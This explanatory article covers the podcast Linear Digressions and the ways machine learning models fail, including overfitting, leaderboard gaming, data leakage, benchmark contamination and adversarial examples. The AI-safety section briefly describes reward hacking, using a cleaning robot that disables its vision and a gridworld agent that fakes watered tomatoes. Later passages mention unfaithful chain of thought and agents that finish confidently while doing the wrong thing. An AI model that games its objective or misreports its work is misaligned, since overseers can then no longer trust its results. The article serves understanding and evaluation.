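# Linear Digressions on how machine learning models fail

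## What is Linear Digressions, and which episodes are about failure?

*Linear Digressions* is a podcast about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Katie Malone and Ben Jaffe made it from 2014 to July 2020, and Malone revived it in February 2026. A typical episode lasts about twenty minutes and explains one idea, often through one research paper. Most episodes are not about failure, and their topics include probability distributions, databases, hiring and running shoes. But the hosts have often returned to models that look excellent in development and then disappoint, and together those episodes cover most of the standard ways machine learning fails.

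### The hosts and the run of the show

Malone came to machine learning from physics. In *Katie Malone Intro to Machine Learning*, an interview for the podcast Software Engineering Radio, Salinas introduced her as a data scientist at Civis Analytics with a Stanford doctorate in particle physics. She also taught the introductory machine learning course at Udacity, an online school. By March 2018, she and a colleague were heading a department at Civis and choosing its projects, according to the *Linear Digressions* episode notes. The notes from autumn 2019 also mention a report on managing data scientists that she wrote with Michelangelo D'Agostino of the company Shoprunner.

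That working life probably explains some of the show's subject matter. Besides academic papers, it covered Google engineers' advice on testing models in live products and the lessons Booking.com's data scientists drew from running their own. One listener's review described the usual format as Katie Malone teaching Ben Jaffe about some aspect of data science. The median episode runs 19 minutes, and the pair released 62 episodes in 2016, their busiest year.

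Jaffe and Malone's *Linear Digressions* had 291 episodes when it stopped. In the farewell episode, on 26 July 2020, the hosts reminisced and gave thanks for a side project that had become a large part of their lives, and did not discuss data science. A two-minute episode called "We're Back", dated 16 February 2026, announced the show's return, and its notes include a joke that not much had happened in the field in the meantime. The feed gives two full episodes an earlier date, 14 February. One covers a study of generative AI and critical thinking, and the other covers a 2017 paper on training a system from human preferences.

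Before the break, the models discussed on the show were usually classifiers or forecasting models, which did things like label X-rays or predict flu seasons. Since the show returned, they have nearly always been large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. Several of the 2026 episodes therefore revisit earlier kinds of failure as they appear in large language models.

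The podcast directory Podfriend, in a listing that runs to 1 June 2026, names both Malone and Jaffe as hosts of *Linear Digressions*. By 30 November, the notes described Malone talking with a co-host named Phoebe. The show had by then reached 335 episodes, 44 of them since the revival. Malone has also been a guest on SuperDataScience, another podcast in the field, whose episode 1029 is titled *How AI Brought a Podcast Back from the Dead*. She linked to it in November 2026, when the data science educator Jon Krohn was a guest on her show.

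### Training data, test data and generalisation

Most of the failures on the show make sense only if the reader knows how developers usually test a model. A developer splits the available examples into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the developer then uses the test data to measure how well it does on examples it wasn't trained on. A good result is evidence of generalisation, meaning that the model has learned something that holds beyond its training examples.

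A small case shows why the split matters. Suppose a seedling grows one centimetre a week and a gardener measures it carelessly, so that a reading can be half a centimetre out. The readings at weeks 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3 cm, and these are the training data. The gardener keeps back the reading for week 4, which is 4 cm, as test data. Now compare two models of the height *h* at week *w*:

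- The best-fitting straight line, *h* = 0.15 + 0.9*w*, misses the four training readings by 0.3 cm on average.
- The cubic curve *h* = 0.5*w*³ − 2.25*w*² + 3.25*w* passes through all four exactly.

The cubic fits the training data perfectly, while the line's fit is mediocre. For week 4, the line predicts 3.75 cm, which is a quarter of a centimetre too low, and the cubic predicts 9 cm.

The cubic failed because it has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass through any four readings, including their measurement errors. This is overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of particular data, so that the score on that data overstates performance on new data. *Can Linear Models Overfit?* (Gundersen, 2020) gives a larger example, a ninth-degree polynomial fitted to data whose underlying relationship is a straight line, and describes the problem as a model too complex for its task. Holding data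 back reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it, so the developer still has to fix it.

Even this check rests on assumptions. The week 4 reading was informative only because the gardener had not used it to pick a curve. If she had tried a hundred curves and kept the one that came closest to 4 cm, the reading would effectively have become training data, and that curve's accuracy on it would mean very little. The check also covers only weeks like the ones she measured, so a good result in mild weather doesn't show how well the curve would predict growth after a frost. And if she wants a healthy plant but measures height because she has a ruler, she can be badly misled, since a seedling that gets too little light often grows tall, thin and weak.

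### Robustness and specification

The frost and the spindly seedling stand for two kinds of failure that people in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, try to distinguish. In a robustness problem, a system with the right objective behaves badly on unusual, changed or hostile inputs. In a specification problem, a system does what its objective rewards, but the objective is not what people wanted.

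*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, is an early and influential statement of both. It covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real systems, and explains most of its points with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover a mess with something it cannot see through. This is a specification problem, of a form that Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking. A robot that learned to clean in an office might also keep the same habits on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. This second failure comes from the change in surroundings, not from a mistake in how the task was described.

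"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five research problems into three groups by where the trouble starts. Two, harmful side effects and reward hacking, start from a wrong objective. Another arises when a good objective exists but is impractical to check often, so the system must rely on limited human oversight. The last two, unsafe exploration and a change in the kind of input, can occur even when the objective is correct.

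A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) made a plainer distinction using a set of toy worlds on small grids. Each world has a reward function, which supplies the agent's score, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted. The researchers called it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are the same but the agent may still do badly. In one world, an agent has to water tomatoes, but it can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered, and the reward depends on how the tomatoes look. In another, an agent learns a safe path around lava and then meets a slightly different layout. Falling into the lava lowers both reward and performance, so the objective is fine and the learned behaviour is at fault.

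A tester can therefore tell the two apart by checking the score when the system fails. The score is bad in a robustness failure, if anyone is measuring it there, but excellent in a specification failure. Trying the system in more places and on stranger inputs will reveal robustness failures using the existing score. Those tests won't reveal a specification failure by themselves, because the score is the faulty part, and somebody has to compare what it measures with what people wanted.

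Some failures don't fit neatly into one category. If a model learns from hospital records that systematically mislabel patients, one can blame the data or say that the labels were a bad specification of disease. Overfitting and leakage (information about the answer reaching a model in training or testing that it would not have in real use) don't fit either category well. Their first effect is to make the model's score too high, which leads people to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected.

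### The episodes about failure

The table lists the main episodes from 2018 onwards about a failing model, a misleading test or a bad measure, and one earlier episode. Dates are from the podcast feed, and repeated episodes have the date of the repeat. *Thresholdout* is dated November 2015 in the feed but 15 May 2016 on the show's own page.

| Date | Episode | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Nov 2015 | Thresholdout: Down with Overfitting | Overfitting to the test data |
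| 15 Jan 2018 | Challenges with Using Machine Learning to Classify Chest X-Rays | Unsuitable training data |
| 12 Feb 2018 | Defining the quality of a machine learning production system | Failure after deployment |
| 26 Feb 2018 | What makes a machine learning algorithm "superhuman"? | Possible leakage behind a claim to beat doctors |
| 26 Mar 2018 | Google Flu Trends | Closest to dataset shift |
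| 13 Aug 2018 | How To Lose At Kaggle (repeat) | Overfitting in a competition |
| 18 Nov 2018 | Limitations of Deep Nets for Computer Vision | Weak spots in image recognition |
| 12 May 2019 | Machine Learning Technical Debt (repeat) | Hidden costs after deployment |
| 25 Nov 2019 | Lessons learned from doing data science, at scale, in industry | Proxy metrics and failure after deployment |
| 23 Dec 2019 | Optimizing for the short-term vs. the long-term | Proxy metric |
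| 5 Jan 2020 | Data scientists: beware of simple metrics | Proxy metric |
| 20 Jan 2020 | Zeroing in on what makes adversarial examples possible | Adversarial examples |
| 13 Apr 2020 | Changing our formulation of AI to avoid runaway risks (interview with Stuart Russell) | Specification |
| 7 Jun 2020 | Racism, the criminal justice system, and data science | Bias in the data, and rival measures of fairness |
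| 19 Jul 2020 | A Reality Check on AI-Driven Medical Assistants | Failure after deployment |
| 14 Feb 2026 | Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | Specification, with a proposed remedy |
| 23 Mar 2026 | The Hot Mess of AI (Mis-)Alignment | Incoherent behaviour |
| 30 Mar 2026 | Benchmarking AI Models | Benchmark contamination and Goodhart's law |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Benchmark Bank Heist | Leakage, to judge by the title |
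| 13 Apr 2026 | Unfaithful Chain of Thought | Stated reasoning that does not match how the model got its answer |
| 25 May 2026 | AI Agent Failure Modes | Errors that build up over a long task |
| 1 Jun 2026 | How Do You Evaluate An AI Agent? | Failures that look like success |
| After 8 Jun 2026 | Agent Trust, Oversight and Control | Human control of agents |

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The notes to the Google Flu Trends episode describe a forecast that went wrong in use, though they don't use the term, and no other notes from 2018 or 2019 come closer to the subject. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, like the gardener's ruler. Goodhart's law is the observation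 that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A benchmark is a standard public test for comparing models, and contamination means that a language model was trained on the test's questions or answers.

Medicine is the most common setting before the break. In January 2018 *Linear Digressions* billed the X-ray episode as part of a series on how "machine learning might not be a silver bullet for solving medical problems", and one of the last episodes before the farewell returned to that theme. Malone also discussed the general subject on other people's shows. The notes to Embedded's *A Good Heuristic for Pain Tolerance*, an interview mostly about machine learning, point readers to the "hilarious ways" of fooling a neural network, the type of model behind modern image recognition. The table omits some related episodes because the failure in them is mainly a human analyst's.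 These include one on common faults in machine learning papers (August 2018) and one on p-hacking (July 2019), the practice of searching data until something looks statistically significant.

The only written record of the episodes is a note for most of them, usually a paragraph long, and the papers that many of the notes link to. A note gives the subject and a linked paper gives the technical argument, but neither can establish how the hosts judged that argument over twenty minutes of conversation. In the March 2026 note on "hot mess" misalignment, for example, *Linear Digressions* suggests that the ruthlessly competent machine of AI doom stories "might not be the AI risk we should actually lose sleep over". That could be Malone's considered opinion or a lively summary of somebody else's paper. The choice of topics is also a poor guide to how common each failure is in practice, since the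 hosts presumably looked for papers that would make good episodes.

The most recent large group of episodes about failure is in a season on AI agents, which began on 20 April 2026. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The notes to "AI Agent Failure Modes" list failures from subtle reasoning errors to breakdowns that cascade through a task. A week later, the podcast described agents "finishing confidently while quietly doing the wrong thing", or looping endlessly without an obvious crash. Malone later devoted an episode to trust, oversight and control.

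## How can a model pass its test without having learned the task?

On 12 December 2016 *Linear Digressions* released "How to Lose at Kaggle", an episode about overfitting in competitions. Kaggle is a website where organisations post data and entrants compete to predict something from it, such as which customers will leave or which scans show a tumour. An entrant can lead for weeks and then finish far down the final rankings, partly because of how Kaggle scores entries.

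### Luck on the leaderboard

Entrants receive training data with the answers, known as labels, and test data without them. They submit predictions for every test example to Kaggle, which has randomly split the examples into two groups and keeps the split secret. The score on one group appears immediately on a public leaderboard. Kaggle reveals the score on the other group only when the competition closes, and this private leaderboard determines the winner.

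The first time a team submits a model, its public score is a fair estimate of its accuracy. Later scores may not be, as Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout*, a post on Google's research blog. A team that changes its model because of a score is like the gardener choosing a curve by its fit to week 4, and the holdout set, the test data that the organiser keeps back, gradually becomes training data. The public score can then keep rising without the model getting any better.

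Random guessing can produce this effect. Suppose the public group has 1,000 yes/no labels. An entrant who guesses at random will get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. If she submits 100 random sets of guesses, her best will typically get about 540 right, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The leaderboard will show 54%, but her true accuracy is 50%, so she will score roughly 50% on the private group.

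She can do better by combining her lucky guesses. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) cites a "boosting" attack, devised by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, which in its simplest form has three steps:

1. Submit 100 random sets of guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

The average set the entrant keeps is right on about 51.3% of the public labels, because she has thrown out the unlucky ones. A majority vote among fifty such sets is right on about 57%. The gain over chance grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 400 submissions would take her to about 64%. The private labels had no influence on which sets she kept, so the majority vote is still right on only about half of them.

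Hardt also tried a version of the attack on simulated labels for the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with $3 million in prize money. It climbed from about 150th place on the public leaderboard to sixth within 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one team made in the real contest.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the server never reported a score, as the private leaderboard does. This protects the prize money, but an entrant who chooses her final model by its public score can still overestimate how well it works.

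### A test set that survives reuse

Most people who build models don't have a service like Kaggle to hold back a second test set. They check a model on their test data, adjust it and check again. In the notes to "Thresholdout: Down with Overfitting", released on 27 November 2015, Linear Digressions warns that people can easily overfit to test data this way, and points to a remedy from privacy research. The episode page links to *The reusable holdout*, the *Science* paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues that Hardt's post summarised.

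Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with artificial data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as its attributes and a coin toss as its label, so no model could truly beat 50%. They split the examples evenly into training data and a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training data, dropped any whose correlation didn't hold in the holdout set, and combined the rest into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored more than 63% on both sets. Each attribute the analyst kept was in effect a lucky guess about the holdout labels, like the submissions that the Kaggle entrant kept. But this analyst wasn't trying to cheat, and checking attributes before using them looks like good practice.

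Thresholdout is an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, set out the full procedure. Somebody first fixes a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*. Each time the analyst asks for an average, such as the share of examples a model gets right, the algorithm does the following:

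1. If the budget has run out, it returns nothing.
2. Otherwise, it computes the average on the training data and on the holdout set, and finds the gap between them.
3. It compares this gap with *T* plus some random noise.
4. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, at no cost to the budget.
5. If the gap is above it, it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, takes one from the budget and redraws part of the threshold's noise.

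Suppose *T* is 0.04 and the noise is small. If a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout set, the reply is "80%", and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If another model scores 90% and 75%, the reply might be 75.3%, and the budget falls by one.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing the people in it. Under this standard, changing any one record must barely alter the probability of any answer. If no single holdout example has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't learn enough about those examples to fit their random quirks. This protection holds even when each question depends on earlier answers, though it weakens with each additional question.

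When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was close to its true accuracy. In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a little real information, and the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The general guarantee lets the total number of questions grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, and the number that reveal overfitting grow with roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* puts the limit for naive reuse at a number of questions proportional to the size of the set. But few projects could rely on the guarantee, because the constants in its proof are very large. An analyst might want 1,000 answers, a budget of 100 questions that reveal overfitting, and a 95% chance that every answer is within ten percentage points of the truth. By the main theorem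 of Dwork and colleagues, she would need about 170 million holdout examples. Their experiment used 10,000, so the method can do far better than the proof guarantees.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Kaggle's two leaderboards also let researchers measure the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Entrants don't see their private scores until a competition ends, so a model's private score approximates its performance on new data. The amount by which its public score exceeds its private score therefore estimates overfitting.

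The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, submissions with higher public scores also tended to have higher private scores, and in the exception the organisers had not split the test data at random. The researchers then looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests, where they expected overfitting to be worst. Public and private scores still matched closely in two of them. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, public scores were about one percentage point higher than private scores, and in a speech recognition contest the private scores were slightly higher.

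A stricter test did show signs of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap would arise by chance if a model's mistakes fell at random into the two groups. Real gaps were often larger, especially among the top submissions. But they were generally small, and with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically detectable. In most competitions, the average gap was within two points either way. Roelofs and colleagues traced the five larger average gaps to test sets that were tiny or unevenly split, including one with 90 public examples and another with recordings from only seven people. They tentatively suggested that a test set should have at least 10,000 examples.

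The coin-flip example helps explain why the number of public labels matters. With 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, the best of 100 random submissions would score about 51.3%, and the majority vote about 52%. Entrants with real models also have a better way to climb the leaderboard, since improving the model raises both scores.

The episodes' warning still holds, but more narrowly. A Kaggle leader can fall far down the final ranking without having overfitted much, because many teams often have almost the same score and ordinary noise is enough to reorder them. For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues studied scores instead of ranks. The entrants they studied also had a reason for restraint, since they knew that the public score would not win the prize. A company team that tunes a model for months on a few hundred examples, with no data held back, has neither that incentive nor the protection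 of a large test set. Overfitting is a real danger for such a team, but reuse of test data is probably not the main reason that models disappoint. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that dataset shift was the more pressing problem.

### Leakage

A larger test set doesn't help if it has the same fault as the training data. *Data Contamination*, the *Linear Digressions* episode of 2 May 2016, is about leakage, although "contamination" now more often refers to language models and public tests. According to its notes, machine learning assumes that "you can't cheat by peeking", which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

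The notes link to *Leakage in Data Mining*, in which Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich tried to define the problem formally. In their definition, a model may predict a target *y* only from legitimate inputs, which are those its user could observe when making the prediction. If the data have dates, every input *x* must come from before the target (*t*ₓ < *t*ᵧ), which they call the no-time-machine requirement.

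Claudia Perlich's own cases show how easily people break the rule. In 2008 the medical division of Siemens ran a contest to detect breast cancer from mammograms. *Breast Cancer Identification*, by Perlich, Melville and colleagues, reported that one of the most important parts of their winning entry was the patient's identification number, which should have been meaningless. In the podcast interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, from Data Skeptic, Perlich explained that the numbers fell into four clusters. About 30% of the patients in the lowest cluster had cancer, and nobody in the highest did. The organisers had pooled records from different sites, some of which screened healthy people while others treated the sick, so the number revealed where a patient had been. Removing it might not have solved the problem, because each site's machines produced slightly different shades of grey,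 and Perlich thought a model could identify the site from the images alone.

Perlich also described a model built at Amazon to find customers who might buy jewellery. It ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Amazon had records only of people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. *Medical Data Mining*, by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, describes a similar flaw in a hospital contest on pneumonia, which they also won. In that contest, a patient with no other diagnosis on file was sure to have pneumonia.

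In all these cases, the pattern was also in the test data, so the model passed its test. Perlich therefore distinguished leakage from ordinary overfitting, which a holdout set can reveal. She detected leakage mainly by asking whether a result was too good to be true. One of her colleagues built a model that predicted that 5% of people had a better than 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement, and she didn't believe that anyone could predict clicks with such confidence. This check works if the analyst already knows roughly how hard the task is, but it will miss a leak that raises a result from 70% to 75% when both are plausible.

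Prevention is more dependable, at least for people who collect their own data. Kaufman and colleagues recommended disciplined data management, followed by a method they called learn-predict separation. A developer records when each fact became known and builds the training examples only from what was known before the moment of prediction. The jewellery model would then have to predict next month's purchases from this month's records. A contestant who receives a finished table of totals can't do this, because the table no longer includes the dates.

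Leakage has also affected published science. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Their Princeton project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. A 2001 review of research on family relations found that none of its 15 papers had separated training data from test data. Subtler errors included using test data when choosing a model's inputs and letting later software records help predict earlier ones. The total doesn't show how common leakage is, since it comes from reviews that found errors.

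### When the test is on the internet

Leakage is harder to avoid with language models because developers train them on text from much of the internet, where the tests are also published. Linear Digressions' *Benchmarking AI Models*, released on 30 March 2026, covers two well-known benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine, law and philosophy. SWE-bench gives a model real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and checks whether it can fix them. Programmers had already fixed those bugs, so the solutions are often online too. Besides this leakage, the episode's notes mention Goodhart's law.

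Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will score 20% + (0.8 × 70%), or 76%, a gain of 6 points. A weaker model that can answer 40% would gain 12 points from the same memorisation and score 52%. Contamination can therefore make models look closer in ability than they are, and if only the weaker model's training data included the test, that model can score higher than the stronger one.

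The episode also covers canary strings, a partial defence. The makers of a benchmark put a long random sequence of characters, which should appear nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. But the method depends on developers running the search, and a person who copies a few questions into a forum post will probably leave the string out. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* concludes that it is very difficult to guarantee that a model was never trained on a benchmark's questions or answers. Checking is even harder for outsiders, who can't look up how much of MMLU or SWE-bench a model was trained on because the leading laboratories seldom publish their training data.

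Laboratories kept reporting both tests long after these doubts were familiar. In 2024, Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* noted that laboratories were still using MMLU to market their models. In November 2025, as Willison recorded, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench's tasks. By February 2026, Lambert and Raschka were discussing how models cheat, in a broadcast with "SWE-Bench Dead" in its title.

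The Kaggle findings offer little reassurance about contamination, because entrants in those contests normally never saw the answers. In one of them, on cancer treatment, a team did find the test data, including the labels, on a public website, and the organisers had to issue a second test set.

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, has newer problems and keeps some of them private. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on the public and private parts, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle's two leaderboards. If the parts are equally hard, a much lower private score is evidence that the model had seen the public problems before.

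## Why do models that test well break on altered or unfamiliar inputs?

Even a test that no model has seen before covers only the kinds of inputs its makers collected. A model can pass it and still fail on a picture that somebody has deliberately altered, or on one from another hospital's scanner. According to its notes, the Linear Digressions episode *Adversarial Examples* (2017) was a roundup of successful attempts to make robust adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that still fool a model when conditions change. Less robust examples may stop working once somebody prints the picture and photographs it from another angle. Because robust ones keep working, they could threaten a camera on the street as well as a program that reads image files.

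### How a tiny change can flip the answer

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a program decides whether the picture shows a cat. The program multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the program no longer labels it "cat", although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

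Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01, which is a hundred times less. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still be highly vulnerable to attack, and its test data will almost never contain the harmful pattern by chance.

For very small changes to the input, a neural network's score behaves roughly like a simple weighted sum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates which change to each pixel would push the network towards a wrong answer. It moves the pixels slightly that way and repeats, keeping the overall change within a fixed limit.

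### Why training leaves models open to attack

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces a model with this weakness. Linear Digressions' *Zeroing in on what makes adversarial examples possible* (2020) returned to the question, with examples such as penguins that a model confidently labels as drum sets. Its notes favour a new argument that the cause lies more in the features of the data than in the algorithms, and link to two papers from an MIT group.

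The earlier paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), described an artificial dataset in which every example is labelled +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, which are random numbers shifted very slightly towards the label. For example, there could be 10,000 of them, each with a shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. A guess from any one weak feature would be right only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

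If an attacker can move every number by 0.06, the lean of 0.03 becomes a lean of 0.03 the other way, and the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign. A developer who looks only at test accuracy will still prefer the average, because it scores 99.9% and the strong feature scores 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both untouched and attacked examples from this data. One that is 99% accurate on untouched examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack. In an attacked example, the strong feature points one way and the weak features the other, so it looks just like an untouched example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such untouched examples make up 5% of the data. To keep its errors to 1%, the classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. It will then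 follow the strong feature equally rarely under attack, when that feature is right 95% of the time, so its accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training examples as an attacker would and trains the model on the results. On this artificial data, adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without an attack. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that it could improve accuracy on unaltered inputs when training examples were scarce, but lowered that accuracy when they used the full datasets. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still describes such a loss of accuracy as common among methods that discourage models from using shortcuts. The theorem doesn't show that the loss always occurs, however, because it covers only data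 in which the robust signal is imperfect.

### Bugs or features?

The later MIT paper tested whether real photographs also contain signals that are useful but easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, they then defined two properties:

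- A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every image.

In the artificial dataset, the strong feature's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak features falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not penalize a model for relying on this fragile average.

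The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. Pick a new label for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that gives, for example, every dog the same wrong label.
3. Alter each photograph slightly until the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Train a second model on the altered photographs with their new labels, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

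To a person, the second model's training data would look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet the model classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly after training with random labels and 43.7% after training with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a selection from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The alterations must have contained patterns that are associated with cats, although people can't see them.

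Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these images produced a model with considerable resistance to attack, so resistance depends on the data as well as the training method. Their account helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since models trained on similar data probably learn many of the same fragile patterns.

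In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each successfully reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*).

Their objections concern what the result means. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple model on robust features alone. With the random labels it scored 23.5%, well above chance, so robust features may explain part of the original result. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8%, below chance. In that version, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a model that relied on it would have scored close to zero. The 43.7% from the fixed rule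 is therefore better evidence that models learn fragile patterns than the higher 63.3% from the random labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the second model scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs.

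Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a good classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but changes of 0.01 were enough to alter his network's output on almost every test image. The network had overfitted to the wrong labels. A network that he stopped training early was robust.

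Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that useful but fragile features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave models open to attack. This answers Nakkiran's objection, but it is more modest than the original paper's title and leaves open how much models rely on the fragile features. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with one standard attack, the second model gave the true label for 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the rule's label for 40.4%, so it had relied more on features people can see. With another attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Researchers were still arguing about the cause six years later. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes its title from a rival explanation, in which networks store more features than they have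 neurons and the features interfere with each other.

### When nobody is attacking

In another Distill comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described fragile features as a special case of models' wider reliance on superficial correlations. These correlations can fail without an attacker when the inputs change, and most users of machine learning are more likely to encounter such a change, for example from a new camera, than a deliberate attack. The podcast had covered weaknesses in image recognition in November 2018, in "Limitations of Deep Nets for Computer Vision".

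Dataset shift, in which the data in use differ from the data behind the model, has three main kinds:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input doesn't. Thailand's eye-screening programme used cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance*, and a diseased eye is still diseased in a blurred photograph.
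- In label shift, some answers become more or less common. A model that learned from hospital patients will meet far fewer sick people in a general screening programme.
- In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer, for instance because doctors have changed the definition of a disease.

The remedies differ too. More varied training images can help when the camera changes, and a developer who knows how common a disease is in the new population can adjust the model's probabilities, but a changed definition requires new labels.

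### A good average can hide a bad subgroup

A model can also perform poorly when new data contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. For its January 2020 episode on metrics, Linear Digressions linked to a paper on this problem, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). Hidden stratification means that one label covers several distinct subgroups that nobody has marked in the data. If a model does badly on a small subgroup, its average score may barely change.

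Their most worrying case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They tested a model on a large public collection of chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, in line with published results. But a radiologist who looked through its misses noticed that many of those patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

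About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test data had a drain, so the test mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital using the model for diagnosis would mainly care about patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, and the score of 0.87 would greatly overstate how well the model works for those patients. The drain works much like leakage, since it reveals a diagnosis that doctors have already made.

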